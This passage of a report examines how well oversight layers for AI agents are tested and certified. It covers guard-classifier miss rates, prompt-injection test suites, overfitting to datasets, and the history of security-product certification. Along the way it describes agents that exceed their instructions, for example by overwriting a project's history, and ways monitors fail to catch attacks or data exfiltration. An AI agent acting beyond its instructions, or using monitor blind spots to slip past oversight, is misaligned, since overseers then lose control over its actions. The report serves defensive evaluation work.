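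Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The estimate is also imprecise, because about nine misses in a sample of 52 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

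### What 48 out of 48 shows

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents an oversight layer that scans the arguments of each tool call for signs of an attack. The layer blocked all 48 attacks in the paper's test suite. It uses fixed patterns instead of a learned model, so it should block the same 48 every time, but how often it would miss other attacks still has to be estimated statistically.

Suppose the 48 attacks were a random sample of those the layer will face, and that it misses a fraction p of them. The chance that it blocks all n attacks in a test is:

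(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For 48 attacks:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 6.1%

A layer that misses 6% of attacks would therefore get a perfect score about one time in twenty. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so it shrinks slowly. The last column below gives the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 independent harmful actions, 1 − (1 − p)^1,000, if the true miss rate p equals the bound.

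| Cases tested with no miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | Chance of a miss in 1,000 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6.1% | almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 10% |

Showing that a miss rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 test cases without a miss. Even at a rate of 0.1%, there is a 63% chance of at least one miss in 1,000 harmful actions. Whether this is acceptable depends on how often harmful actions arise and how much damage one can do.

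A test can also allow some misses if it has more cases. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 cases with no misses, 93 with one, or 124 with two. The tester has to choose the plan in advance. Someone who starts with 59 cases and adds more after each failure has several chances to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

Aegis wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false alarm rate of 1.2%, which fits a true rate between about 0.4% and 2.6%. But Yuan and colleagues traced all six to legitimate database queries that resembled an attack because they contained an "or" condition. The rate could therefore be much higher at a company whose agents often run such queries, and almost zero at one whose agents never use a database.

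### When the bounds do not apply

These bounds assume that the test cases are independent and drawn at random from the same population as the actions the layer will face. Few published tests meet either condition.

Yuan and colleagues selected their 48 attacks from documented techniques. Aegis has patterns for six of the suite's seven categories, so the perfect score mainly shows that the patterns work on the kinds of attack they were written for. Madatha's blocklist tests had the same limitation. The 6.1% bound would apply to new attacks only if they resembled the 48. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss variants it hasn't encountered.

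The miss rates for Claude Code's classifier differ between sets of test cases, which shows how much the choice of cases matters. The first two figures below date from March 2026. The others come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, and include results from a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work.

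| Harmful actions tested | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from a study of human reviewers | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, before Anthropic improved the classifier | 12% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after the improvements | 7% |

Anthropic changed the classifier during the year, which may account for some of the variation. But the first two figures are for the same version, and one is three times the other. None of the five is the rate a particular company should expect, and Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

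Human reviewers, the alternative to a guard model, also make mistakes. In the study of human reviewers, each of 1,053 paid testers received one dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. They worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than developers protecting their own code, but their rejection rate also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

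Related test cases cause a different problem. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in Claude Code, with the classifier switched on. None of the 720 attempts against each model succeeded. If all 720 were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. If repeating a scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 72 cases, and the bound would be 4.1%. The right bound probably lies between the two. The test is also weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because even without it the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, on average, against Anthropic's latest models.

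The bounds do not hold when an attacker chooses the cases, because an attacker who finds one miss can reuse it. Attackers who adapt to a defence can often defeat it even if it passes fixed tests. Trębacz and colleagues report that their own red teams (testers who play the attacker) found cases where Auto-review wrongly approved an action. Fixed tests are still useful for comparing versions and catching regressions, but an operator also needs people who keep looking for new misses.

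Their findings are most informative when someone tests the repairs on attacks other than the ones that prompted them. After Apollo Research shared its successful attacks and Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks it had withheld. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version would have missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version would have caught.

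### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

Developers often train guard models on public collections of harmful prompts, and others then test them on the same or similar collections. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) measured the effect of this overlap by giving ten guard models 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. These guards judge whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, not whether a tool call is. The table shows how often five of them gave the right answer.

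| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Some of these differences are misleading, because more than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B approved nearly everything, so it got many answers right in the public set and few in the new one. Young's totals imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, which is no clear sign of decline. Qwen3Guard did decline, from catching about 90% of the harmful public prompts to at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

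Young acknowledges that the results can't prove the cause. Qwen3Guard may have learned the public prompts during training, but Young also wrote the new prompts to sound like ordinary business or research requests, which would make them harder for any guard.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using only existing prompts. The study trained simple classifiers on 18 datasets, using the internal activity of four language models as input. The usual test mixes the datasets together and holds back some of the prompts. The study also held back one whole dataset at a time, so that each classifier was tested on a source it had not been trained on. It scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Scores were 8.0 to 16.5 points higher on the usual test than when whole datasets were held back.

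The likely reason is that each dataset has a recognisable style. The researchers trained a classifier that identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. A guard can therefore do well by recognising a dataset's style, which won't help against attacks from elsewhere.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports that one widely used detector got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 unfamiliar prompts. *GuardNet* attributes the drop to memorisation, but the detector may have failed mainly because it was tested on a task it wasn't designed for. It was built to recognise prompt injection, and the unfamiliar prompts are plainly worded harmful and harmless requests.

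ToolRosetta is closer to the work of an oversight layer, because it tests guards that judge tool calls. Demirkiran used a program to rewrite each call as a shell command or a line of Python, then converted it back to check that the tool and arguments were unchanged, so the correct verdict was the same in every form. Four of the five specialised guards gave more false alarms for shell commands. One of them, TS-Guard, went from blocking 7.8% of harmless calls to 29%. It also caught slightly more harmful calls, but not enough to make up for the false alarms.

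Three of those four guards were designed to judge plans or whole sequences of actions. They were inaccurate in this test even before the rewriting, so their results are weaker evidence. The best comparison is between TS-Guard and StepGuard, a newer guard from the same research group, because both were built to judge single steps. StepGuard's error rates hardly changed. Sensitivity to wording is therefore avoidable, but an operator can't assume that a guard lacks it until someone has tested the forms that the agent uses. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found the same kind of error in prompt-injection detectors, where changing the structure around a prompt mainly raised false alarms.

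Better test design can remove some of these distortions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that deletes duplicates across datasets, holds out whole datasets and fixes one alarm threshold in advance. The fixed threshold matters because adjusting the threshold for each dataset makes a guard look better, and an operator can't make that adjustment for attacks that haven't happened yet.

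### What can be specified exactly

The code that calls a guard model and acts on its verdict can follow fixed rules. A laboratory can test this code by replacing the guard with a stand-in that returns whatever the test requires, much as ACGP's vectors supply fixed scores. Anthropic's *permission modes* and OpenAI's *Auto-review* already document much of this behaviour for Claude Code and Codex respectively. The last column lists a suggested test for each rule.

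| Situation | Documented behaviour | Test with a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule forbids the call | Claude Code blocks it without asking the classifier | Approve everything; the call must not run |
| The guard returns no verdict, or an unreadable one | Claude Code blocks the action | Return nothing, then nonsense; neither call may run |
| The guard takes too long | Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial | Delay the answer; the agent must receive a timeout |
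| The guard keeps denying requests | Codex interrupts the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Deny three requests; the turn must stop |
| Someone needs to examine past reviews | Codex keeps transcripts by default | Deny a request; the transcript must contain it |

Unreadable verdicts deserve their own test because they can be common. Young found two guards that, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. If the surrounding code blocks only when it receives the word "unsafe", it will treat all of those answers as approval.

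An operator can also keep the guard's version fixed, including its model, instructions and threshold. In Young's tests, changing only the instruction template moved one guard's accuracy from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's stayed within one point. Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the classifier now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Operators can choose the model, but Anthropic describes cases in which another takes over, such as when the default is unavailable. The log should record which model produced each verdict so that an auditor can tell whether the published error rates apply.

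A published error rate is useful only if readers also know where the cases came from, how many were distinct, who labelled them and which version of the guard the testers used. The operator of the research assistant could require a test in which a laboratory collects 124 new emails that disclose confidential information and are typical of the operator's business. The guard would pass if it missed no more than two, which would show a miss rate below 5% for emails of that kind. A second limit, on the number of harmless emails blocked, would prevent a supplier from passing with a guard that blocks everything. The laboratory could also write each email in several ways, but it should count all versions of an email as one case.

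A written rule is safer than a guard for actions that must never happen. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when a user needs "a hard guarantee" for a limit stated in conversation, such as an instruction not to publish any code. The classifier normally applies these limits, but they can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. The research assistant's operator could similarly let it email only a fixed list of recipients and use the guard to check what those emails contain. If the guard misses a disclosure, the email still can't go to a stranger.

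## How well has certification worked for security products?

Few companies can run all of these tests on a product they are thinking of buying. Most rely on a certificate, which is a named body's formal statement that the product meets certain requirements. Certification usually involves three separate organisations. A laboratory tests the product, an accreditation body checks that the laboratory is competent, and a certifier reviews the laboratory's findings and issues the certificate.

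Governments have certified security products in this way for about thirty years. Their schemes have caught many faults before products reached buyers, but they have also certified products with serious flaws, in one case for 14 years.

### A cryptographic module's route to a certificate

The United States and Canada started the Cryptographic Module Validation Program in 1995. A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts and signs data and stores keys. It may be a software library, a chip or a whole router. US federal agencies use the programme's results when they buy equipment.

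The algorithm tests described earlier are only a first step. A module needs certificates for its algorithms, but NIST notes that having them does not validate the module. The standard that applied until recently, FIPS 140-2, covered eleven areas of design and implementation, according to NIST (2014). Its successor is FIPS 140-3. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the stages:

1. The vendor signs a contract with an accredited laboratory and hands over the module and its documentation.
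2. The laboratory tests the module against a published set of test requirements. It then sends its documents to the government programme, with a signed letter recommending validation.
3. NIST collects a fee for some kinds of submission.
4. Government reviewers read the documents and send comments. The laboratory answers them and does more testing if necessary.
5. After a final review, the module gets a certificate number and a place on a public list.

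The vendor may choose any accredited laboratory, so a laboratory known for strictness could lose customers. Accreditation is meant to limit the harm from this incentive. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* covers monitoring visits, a code of ethics, and the suspension and revocation of a laboratory's accreditation.

The most direct evidence that the programme catches faults is old. A NIST handout from about 2011 reported that 61% of the modules brought in for testing had security flaws that vendors corrected during testing. NIST concluded that, without the programme, the government would have had less than an even chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. The figure came from the laboratories, which had an interest in showing that their work was useful, and it doesn't show how serious the flaws were. Even so, most of the modules needed corrections when their vendors had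 presumably thought they were ready.

Buyers can also compare results, because every module at a given security level is tested against the same requirements. They can look up the exact version that a laboratory tested, which most software suppliers don't offer.

### Common Criteria and the vendor's own claims

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating products including operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. More than thirty countries recognise its certificates. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes a process in which a private laboratory evaluates evidence that the vendor has prepared, and a national authority then reviews the laboratory's work.

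The main difference is that the vendor writes the claims, in a document called the security target, which states what the product does and which parts the laboratory will examine. Patel (2026) points out in *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation* that a vendor can therefore get a certificate for a product whose most popular features no laboratory has examined. The US scheme limits this freedom by requiring the security target to exactly match a published profile for that type of product.

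Patel evaluated products at an accredited US laboratory between 2019 and 2021. In one typical failure, the security target lists twelve combinations of encryption algorithms, and the tester finds that the product offers only nine. The prescribed tests are good at exposing this kind of mismatch, but they check each requirement separately, so they can miss faults that appear only when two features interact.

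Refusals are also harder to document than successes. When a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recorded traffic shows that the connection closed but not why, so the evidence depends partly on the tester's notes.

Buyers may also overestimate how thoroughly laboratories search for weaknesses. When a product is evaluated against a profile, the laboratory looks for publicly known flaws that might apply and tests whether they do. It assumes an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. Patel's account is based on one person's experience at one laboratory, but it cites the published methodology for these limits.

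### Certification without a laboratory

Some protocol communities let developers test their own software. The OpenID Foundation maintains a protocol for logging in to one website with an account from another. Since 2015, developers have been able to run its conformance suite, sign a declaration that their software conforms and submit the results, which the foundation publishes. Vendors of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, also run a public suite and send their results to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which checks them before letting vendors call their product "Certified Kubernetes". To stay certified, a vendor must submit a newer version at least once a year.

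| Scheme | Who decides what to test | Who runs the tests | Who stands behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Canadian module validation | Governments | A laboratory the vendor chooses | Governments |
| Common Criteria | The vendor, often within a published profile | A laboratory the vendor chooses | A national authority |
| OpenID | The OpenID Foundation | The developer | The developer, in a signed declaration |
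| Kubernetes | The Kubernetes community | The vendor | The Cloud Native Computing Foundation |

Self-certification works best when the tests are public and automatic, because a customer or competitor can rerun them and expose a false claim. It is also quick enough to repeat for each release. But passing these tests mainly shows that products work together, not that they would withstand an attack.

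### ROCA: certified code, unsound method

In January 2017, researchers at Masaryk University and two partner organisations found that Infineon chips were generating weak encryption keys. Someone who knew only the public half of a key could work out the secret half. In *ROCA: Vulnerable RSA Generation*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be hundreds of times higher. Devices with the flaw had held Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 certificates since at least 2012, about five years before the researchers discovered it.

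The faulty code was a shortcut for finding large prime numbers quickly on a small chip. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had certified the code as part of a larger software library, and the evaluations had found no mathematical weakness.

The evaluators may never have looked for a flaw in the design. Schubert (2017), in *ROCA: Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out*, a post for the security company RSA, argues that Common Criteria certifies that a vendor has implemented a function securely, not that the function itself is secure. On this view, ROCA resembles the weakness in HAWK, in that the code did what its designers intended but the design was unsound.

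Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, put more of the blame on secrecy. The method seems never to have had a public review, and they quote the researchers who found the flaw as saying that the certification process awards extra points if the design is hard for attackers to obtain. The two explanations fit together, because a mistake can go unnoticed if the laboratory doesn't judge the method and outsiders can't see it.

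Public certificates only partly helped to trace the damage. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs what governments could have learned from a June 2017 memo that named two affected products. The products' certificates referred to certificates for the underlying chips, and over a hundred other certificates referred to those same chip certificates. Following these references would not have led to Estonia's national identity card, because it used a different certified chip with the same faulty library. The Estonian government got the information only in September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with the card. A list of the software components in each certified product would have made the connection much easier to find.

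### EUCLEAK: about 80 evaluations

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, September 2024) reported another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library. The time the chip took for one step of signing a message depended on secret data, so someone with physical access to the chip, expensive equipment and the right skills could recover the signing key. The flaw affected YubiKey 5 login devices made before May 2024, among other products. NinjaLab, Roche's company, says it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level.

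Schubert's explanation doesn't work here, because evaluators of secure chips do look for secrets that leak through timing. They can also read the source code, which Roche could not. They may have missed the flaw partly because nobody had published an attack of this type on the calculation involved, and an earlier paper had treated the calculation as safe for that reason. Evaluators who work from known attacks would have had little cause to suspect it. Patel says of evaluation in general that a standard can require a laboratory to search for flaws but cannot prescribe the steps for finding an unknown one.

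The 80 evaluations were also far from independent. Many were renewals for the same chips, and one family in Roche's list received seven certificates between 2015 and 2024. Once the first evaluators had accepted the calculation, later ones probably had little reason to check it again.

Roche advises people to keep using a login device with the flaw rather than none, because it still protects them from fake login pages, which are a far more common danger than someone taking the device apart.

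### The wider record

ROCA and EUCLEAK are well known because they were serious, so they can't show how certified products usually fare. Janovsky and colleagues collected 5,356 Common Criteria certificates and used a program to match them with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. They could link only 684 certificates to product names in the database, and 362 products had at least one known flaw. They left smart cards out of the main analysis because that industry seldom reports flaws to the database.

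About 59% of the flaws became public after the product's certification date, so the laboratories would have had to discover those themselves. The other 41% were already public. Some of these may be matching errors, since about one match in ten was wrong in a sample the researchers checked by hand. Others may lie in parts of a product that the vendor had left out of the evaluation. The laboratories should have found the rest by searching public sources.

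Products that had undergone stricter evaluation tended to have less severe flaws, but nearly as many of them. The correlation between a product's overall assurance level and the average severity of its flaws was −0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1. The relationship is modest, and strict evaluation may not be the cause, since vendors willing to pay for a high level may also build more carefully.

### Certified or patched

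A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, and Patel says it is most accurate on the day it is issued. When the vendor later fixes a security flaw, customers must choose between the certified version, which still has the flaw, and the corrected version, which has no certificate.

Roche informed Infineon of the EUCLEAK vulnerability in April 2024, and the company had a working correction by late July. When Roche published the findings on 3 September, the corrected library had not, as far as NinjaLab knew, passed a Common Criteria evaluation. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that the BSI later issued three certificates for Infineon security chips with updated software. Apple's CoreCrypto had a similar problem. Every validated version contained an infinite-loop bug, so an agency that insisted on a validated version would have had to accept the bug.

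Common Criteria lets vendors extend a certificate to a slightly changed product without a full evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 of these maintenance updates for products with known flaws. One update left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that users would keep it switched off. Another corrected three flaws that had been public since before the product was certified three years earlier.

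US policy has started to favour patching. In January 2025 FedRAMP, the federal government's approval programme for cloud services, adopted a policy of accepting patched successors of a validated module, so a cloud supplier can fix a flaw without waiting for a new certificate.

Certification can take more than a year. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module shows that it spent at least 341 days on NIST's list of modules in process, 250 of them before review began. The entry for an Amazon module shows at least 377 days, 329 of them before review. These two examples may not be typical, and they leave out the laboratory's earlier work. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* puts the whole process at 18 to 30 months, though Keyfactor sells security software and has a reason to urge customers to start early. On that estimate, a vendor that released a patch every month would be at least 18 versions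 past the certified one by the time the certificate arrived.

The FIPS 140 queue has shortened this year. It held 244 modules on 24 July 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), and 201 on 6 September, according to a later snapshot. NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows 181 on 30 November.

The November list also suggests that the delay now comes later in the process. Of the 172 modules that NIST names, only 13 were waiting for a review to start, and nine of those had reached that stage since late October. The other four, all from the memory-chip maker SK hynix, had waited since 2025. They may be waiting for the laboratory to pay NIST's fee, which it must do before a review can begin. About 50 modules were back with their laboratories, which had to answer reviewers' comments, and more government reviewers would not speed up that work.

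Certificates can also lapse when the standard changes. The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026, the programme's deadline for that standard. *What Happens on September 21, 2026?* (Gervis, 2025) explains that vendors can't use historical certificates to support new sales to federal agencies. *FIPS 140-2 Expiration Date* adds that existing installations do not automatically become unusable. The deadline changed the standard that the government would accept but did not make the modules less secure, so an expired certificate is not by itself evidence of a fault.

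### When the tester works for the tested

In both government schemes, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. The best evidence on whether such an arrangement distorts results comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions.

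About half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' visits, without warning.
- In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to the accuracy of their readings.

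Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report a pass. Some auditors worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants in the reformed system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

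The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat visits. A companion report by the same researchers, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives early results from a separate change that raised government inspections from about two a year to about four. Inspectors cited more violations, but penalties were still several steps away, and pollution did not fall significantly.

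The finding applies only partly to security laboratories. They have the same conflict of interest, and the threat of losing accreditation may not be enough to keep them honest, since Gujarat's auditors already risked losing their licences for dishonesty. But Gujarat was an extreme case. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them. The regulator also gave most audit reports only a cursory look, whereas NIST's reviewers question the laboratories' findings before issuing a certificate. Nobody has run a similar trial with security laboratories, and both ROCA and EUCLEAK can be explained without dishonesty.

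Repeat testing is probably the easiest of the four changes to copy. Emissions vary from day to day, so two honest readings of a chimney can differ. But a second laboratory can run the same tests on the same version of a program with the same settings, so any disagreement would be much harder to attribute to normal variation.

Another risk of certifying with little testing is that certified products may be less trustworthy than the rest. Benjamin Edelman compared websites certified by TRUSTe, a well-known issuer of the trust seals that sites display to reassure visitors, with other popular sites. He used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. By this measure, 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

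Edelman's explanation is that sites visitors would otherwise distrust gain the most from a seal, and TRUSTe checked too little to keep them out. Sites with a stricter competitor's seal, BBBOnline, were slightly more trustworthy than average. The comparison is imperfect because TRUSTe's seal mainly concerned privacy policies, which SiteAdvisor didn't rate, and nearly 95% of the certified sites had no problem. It is also weak evidence about schemes with demanding laboratory tests, which a bad product is likely to fail. TRUSTe's seal is more like a compliance badge that a supplier can get by filling in a form. OpenID's scheme also relies on the developer's word, but anyone who doubts a declaration can read the published results and rerun the tests.

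## Who could certify oversight layers for AI agents?

Makers of oversight layers mostly vouch for their own products. Microsoft also keeps a public list of other organisations' implementations that conform to its toolkit's specifications. To join, an organisation runs the test suite, links to a run in which every test passed, and submits an entry with the product's name, conformance level and a contact person. Microsoft asks for at least one deployment but says "evaluation counts", so a company can join before any customer relies on its product. The list has four entries, and only one, from a company called Dayos, mentions production use.

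A company with a proprietary product may show its test run to the list's maintainers under a non-disclosure agreement, so buyers can't check the claim. The published rules don't require anyone to rerun the tests, and they include no expiry date or procedure for removing an entry. Claims at the Advanced level need more evidence, including a sample of the audit log with at least one escalated call, but the claimant chooses the sample.

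### Tiers and maturity levels

In the Model Context Protocol project, the maintainers of a software development kit assess it themselves, post their evidence and pass the conformance threshold. A working group, rather than the maintainers, then decides on the kit's tier and records its reasons. The project also requires published test results for each official kit. The group can lower a kit's tier if the kit fails tests or if issues go unaddressed for two months. An oversight-layer scheme could sensibly copy these rules, though the tiers themselves don't grade oversight.

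The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, instead grades agents. Under its *Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), a new agent starts as an "Intern" that can only read data. It can rise to "Junior", "Senior" and finally "Principal", which acts on its own within an approved area. Each promotion requires a minimum time at the previous level, a clean incident record, security checks and sign-off. The people who sign off all work for the organisation that runs the agent. A Principal agent drops back automatically after a significant incident.

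One of the promotion criteria is weak. An agent can become a Senior only if people have accepted more than 95% of its recommendations. A rate that high could mean that the recommendations were good, or that the reviewers approved almost everything, as the paid testers in Anthropic's study did with dangerous commands. The Alliance itself lists approval fatigue among the risks at this level.

Microsoft graded its own toolkit against the framework in *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026), which clearly warns that it is "NOT a validated certification". Its summary counts 18 of 25 requirements as fully met and seven as partially met, but the detailed entries mark only six as partial. The seventh gap concerns the toolkit's .NET version, which uses a weaker substitute for digital signatures. Microsoft's conformance page shortens the result to "25/25 requirements". An outside assessor would probably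 have corrected the count and reported that some requirements were only partially met.

The Alliance also runs a certification programme called STAR for AI. According to Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026), its levels range from self-assessment to a Level 2 that requires third-party certification to ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers how a company manages its AI, including its policies and lines of responsibility, so a company could meet it while its gateway ran in observe mode. Organisations that certify AI management systems have their own international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which the British standards body BSI has published.

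### AIUC-1

The AIUC-1 certification comes closer to testing an oversight layer, because outsiders attack a working agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and accountability, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the certification process from the perspective of Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited. AIUC looks for gaps in the customer's controls, helps close them and runs adversarial tests. Then an audit firm judges the evidence. This usually takes four to eight weeks. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* adds that a certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the agent has technical testing at least every three months. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* calls the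 testing "continuous", which overstates the frequency of a quarterly schedule.

Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. Sensiba sells these audits, but if auditors do read the configuration and logs, they have a good chance of noticing a layer in observe mode, which a test of the product alone would miss.

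The adversarial prompts provide less evidence about the layer because they test it together with the model, although Schellman describes the testing as validating "product guardrails". If the model refuses a malicious request, it never issues a tool call, and the layer has nothing to block. An agent with a cautious model could therefore pass with a broken layer. To test the layer separately, a laboratory has to replace the model with a script that issues the forbidden calls.

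Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money, because AIUC would have to pay when certified agents caused damage. That incentive is real, but it applies only to the share of the losses that AIUC bears, and certification fees arrive long before any claims. AIUC also helps customers fix their gaps before testing them, so it partly tests its own advice.

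| Scheme | What it grades | Who tests | Who pays | What outsiders can see | How a claimant can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's list | Implementations of its toolkit's specifications | The claimant | The claimant | The entry, and the test run unless it is confidential | No published rule |
| Model Context Protocol tiers | Software development kits | The kit's maintainers | The kit's maintainers | Test results, tier and reasons | Four weeks of failed tests, or two months of neglected issues |
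| Agentic Trust Framework | Agents | The organisation that runs the agent | The same organisation | Nothing, unless the organisation publishes it | Demotion after an incident |
| AIUC-1 | Agents, within a scope the vendor chooses | AIUC, then an audit firm the vendor chooses | The vendor | A certificate; buyers can ask for the latest retest | Expiry after 12 months, or a missed retest |

### What governments required by December 2026

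In the United States, *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* cites the launch of an AI Agent Standards Initiative by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a sign that NIST's standards for agents are still being written. NIST's older AI Risk Management Framework is guidance, with no direct route to a certificate. Like AIUC-1, it states what a company should control but not how. For example, AIUC-1's control B006 is to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions", but an auditor still has to decide what evidence would show that a layer does so.

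The same paper describes two other American measures. In April 2026, bank regulators issued guidance on managing model risk. They excluded generative and agentic AI from it but still hold each bank responsible for governing those systems. A joint advisory from the US agencies CISA and NSA and allied governments recommends evaluating the policy at every call, not just when the agent starts. That advice concerns the oversight layer directly but doesn't set a test.

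The European Union's AI Act puts most of its technical duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For most high-risk uses, the provider can assess whether its system conforms without involving an outside body. The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards from the European standards organisations, and a system that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that the Act does not explicitly address agents, and in February 2026 it advised companies to watch for guidance from the European Commission.

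These rules cover an oversight layer mainly when it is part of a high-risk system, where it might supply the logs or the human approval that the Act requires. A filing-search assistant would probably not count as high-risk. The Act also requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on what information and access they will provide, but it exempts most free and open-source components, and Microsoft's toolkit is open source.

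Some suppliers and industry groups publish tables that match their controls to articles of the Act, and buyers should check them. Microsoft's table summarises Article 12 as "tamper-evident logging", but the article requires automatic logs and doesn't mention tampering. The Alliance's table links incident response to Article 62, but in the final Act that article concerns support for small companies, and the duty to report serious incidents is in Article 73. Both organisations describe their tables as indicative or illustrative.

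The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further on outside checks, but only for the companies that signed it. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to four layers of safeguards for frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees the other three layers. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

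Each company has since agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, which is an awkward order. Since the standards are internal, a company may end up setting the test that its own auditor applies.

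The auditors may examine oversight layers, depending on which description of their job the companies follow. The accord has them assess the controls, which could include a layer that checks an agent's actions. The White House's December statement, which Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes their job as "to monitor model safety", which an auditor could do by testing models alone. Under the accord's broader description, audits could cover the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions, since Anthropic signed the accord, but would not cover Microsoft's toolkit, since Microsoft did not sign.

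None of these measures requires anyone to test an oversight layer as a product, so buyers who want such a test will have to arrange it among themselves.

### Five possible certifiers

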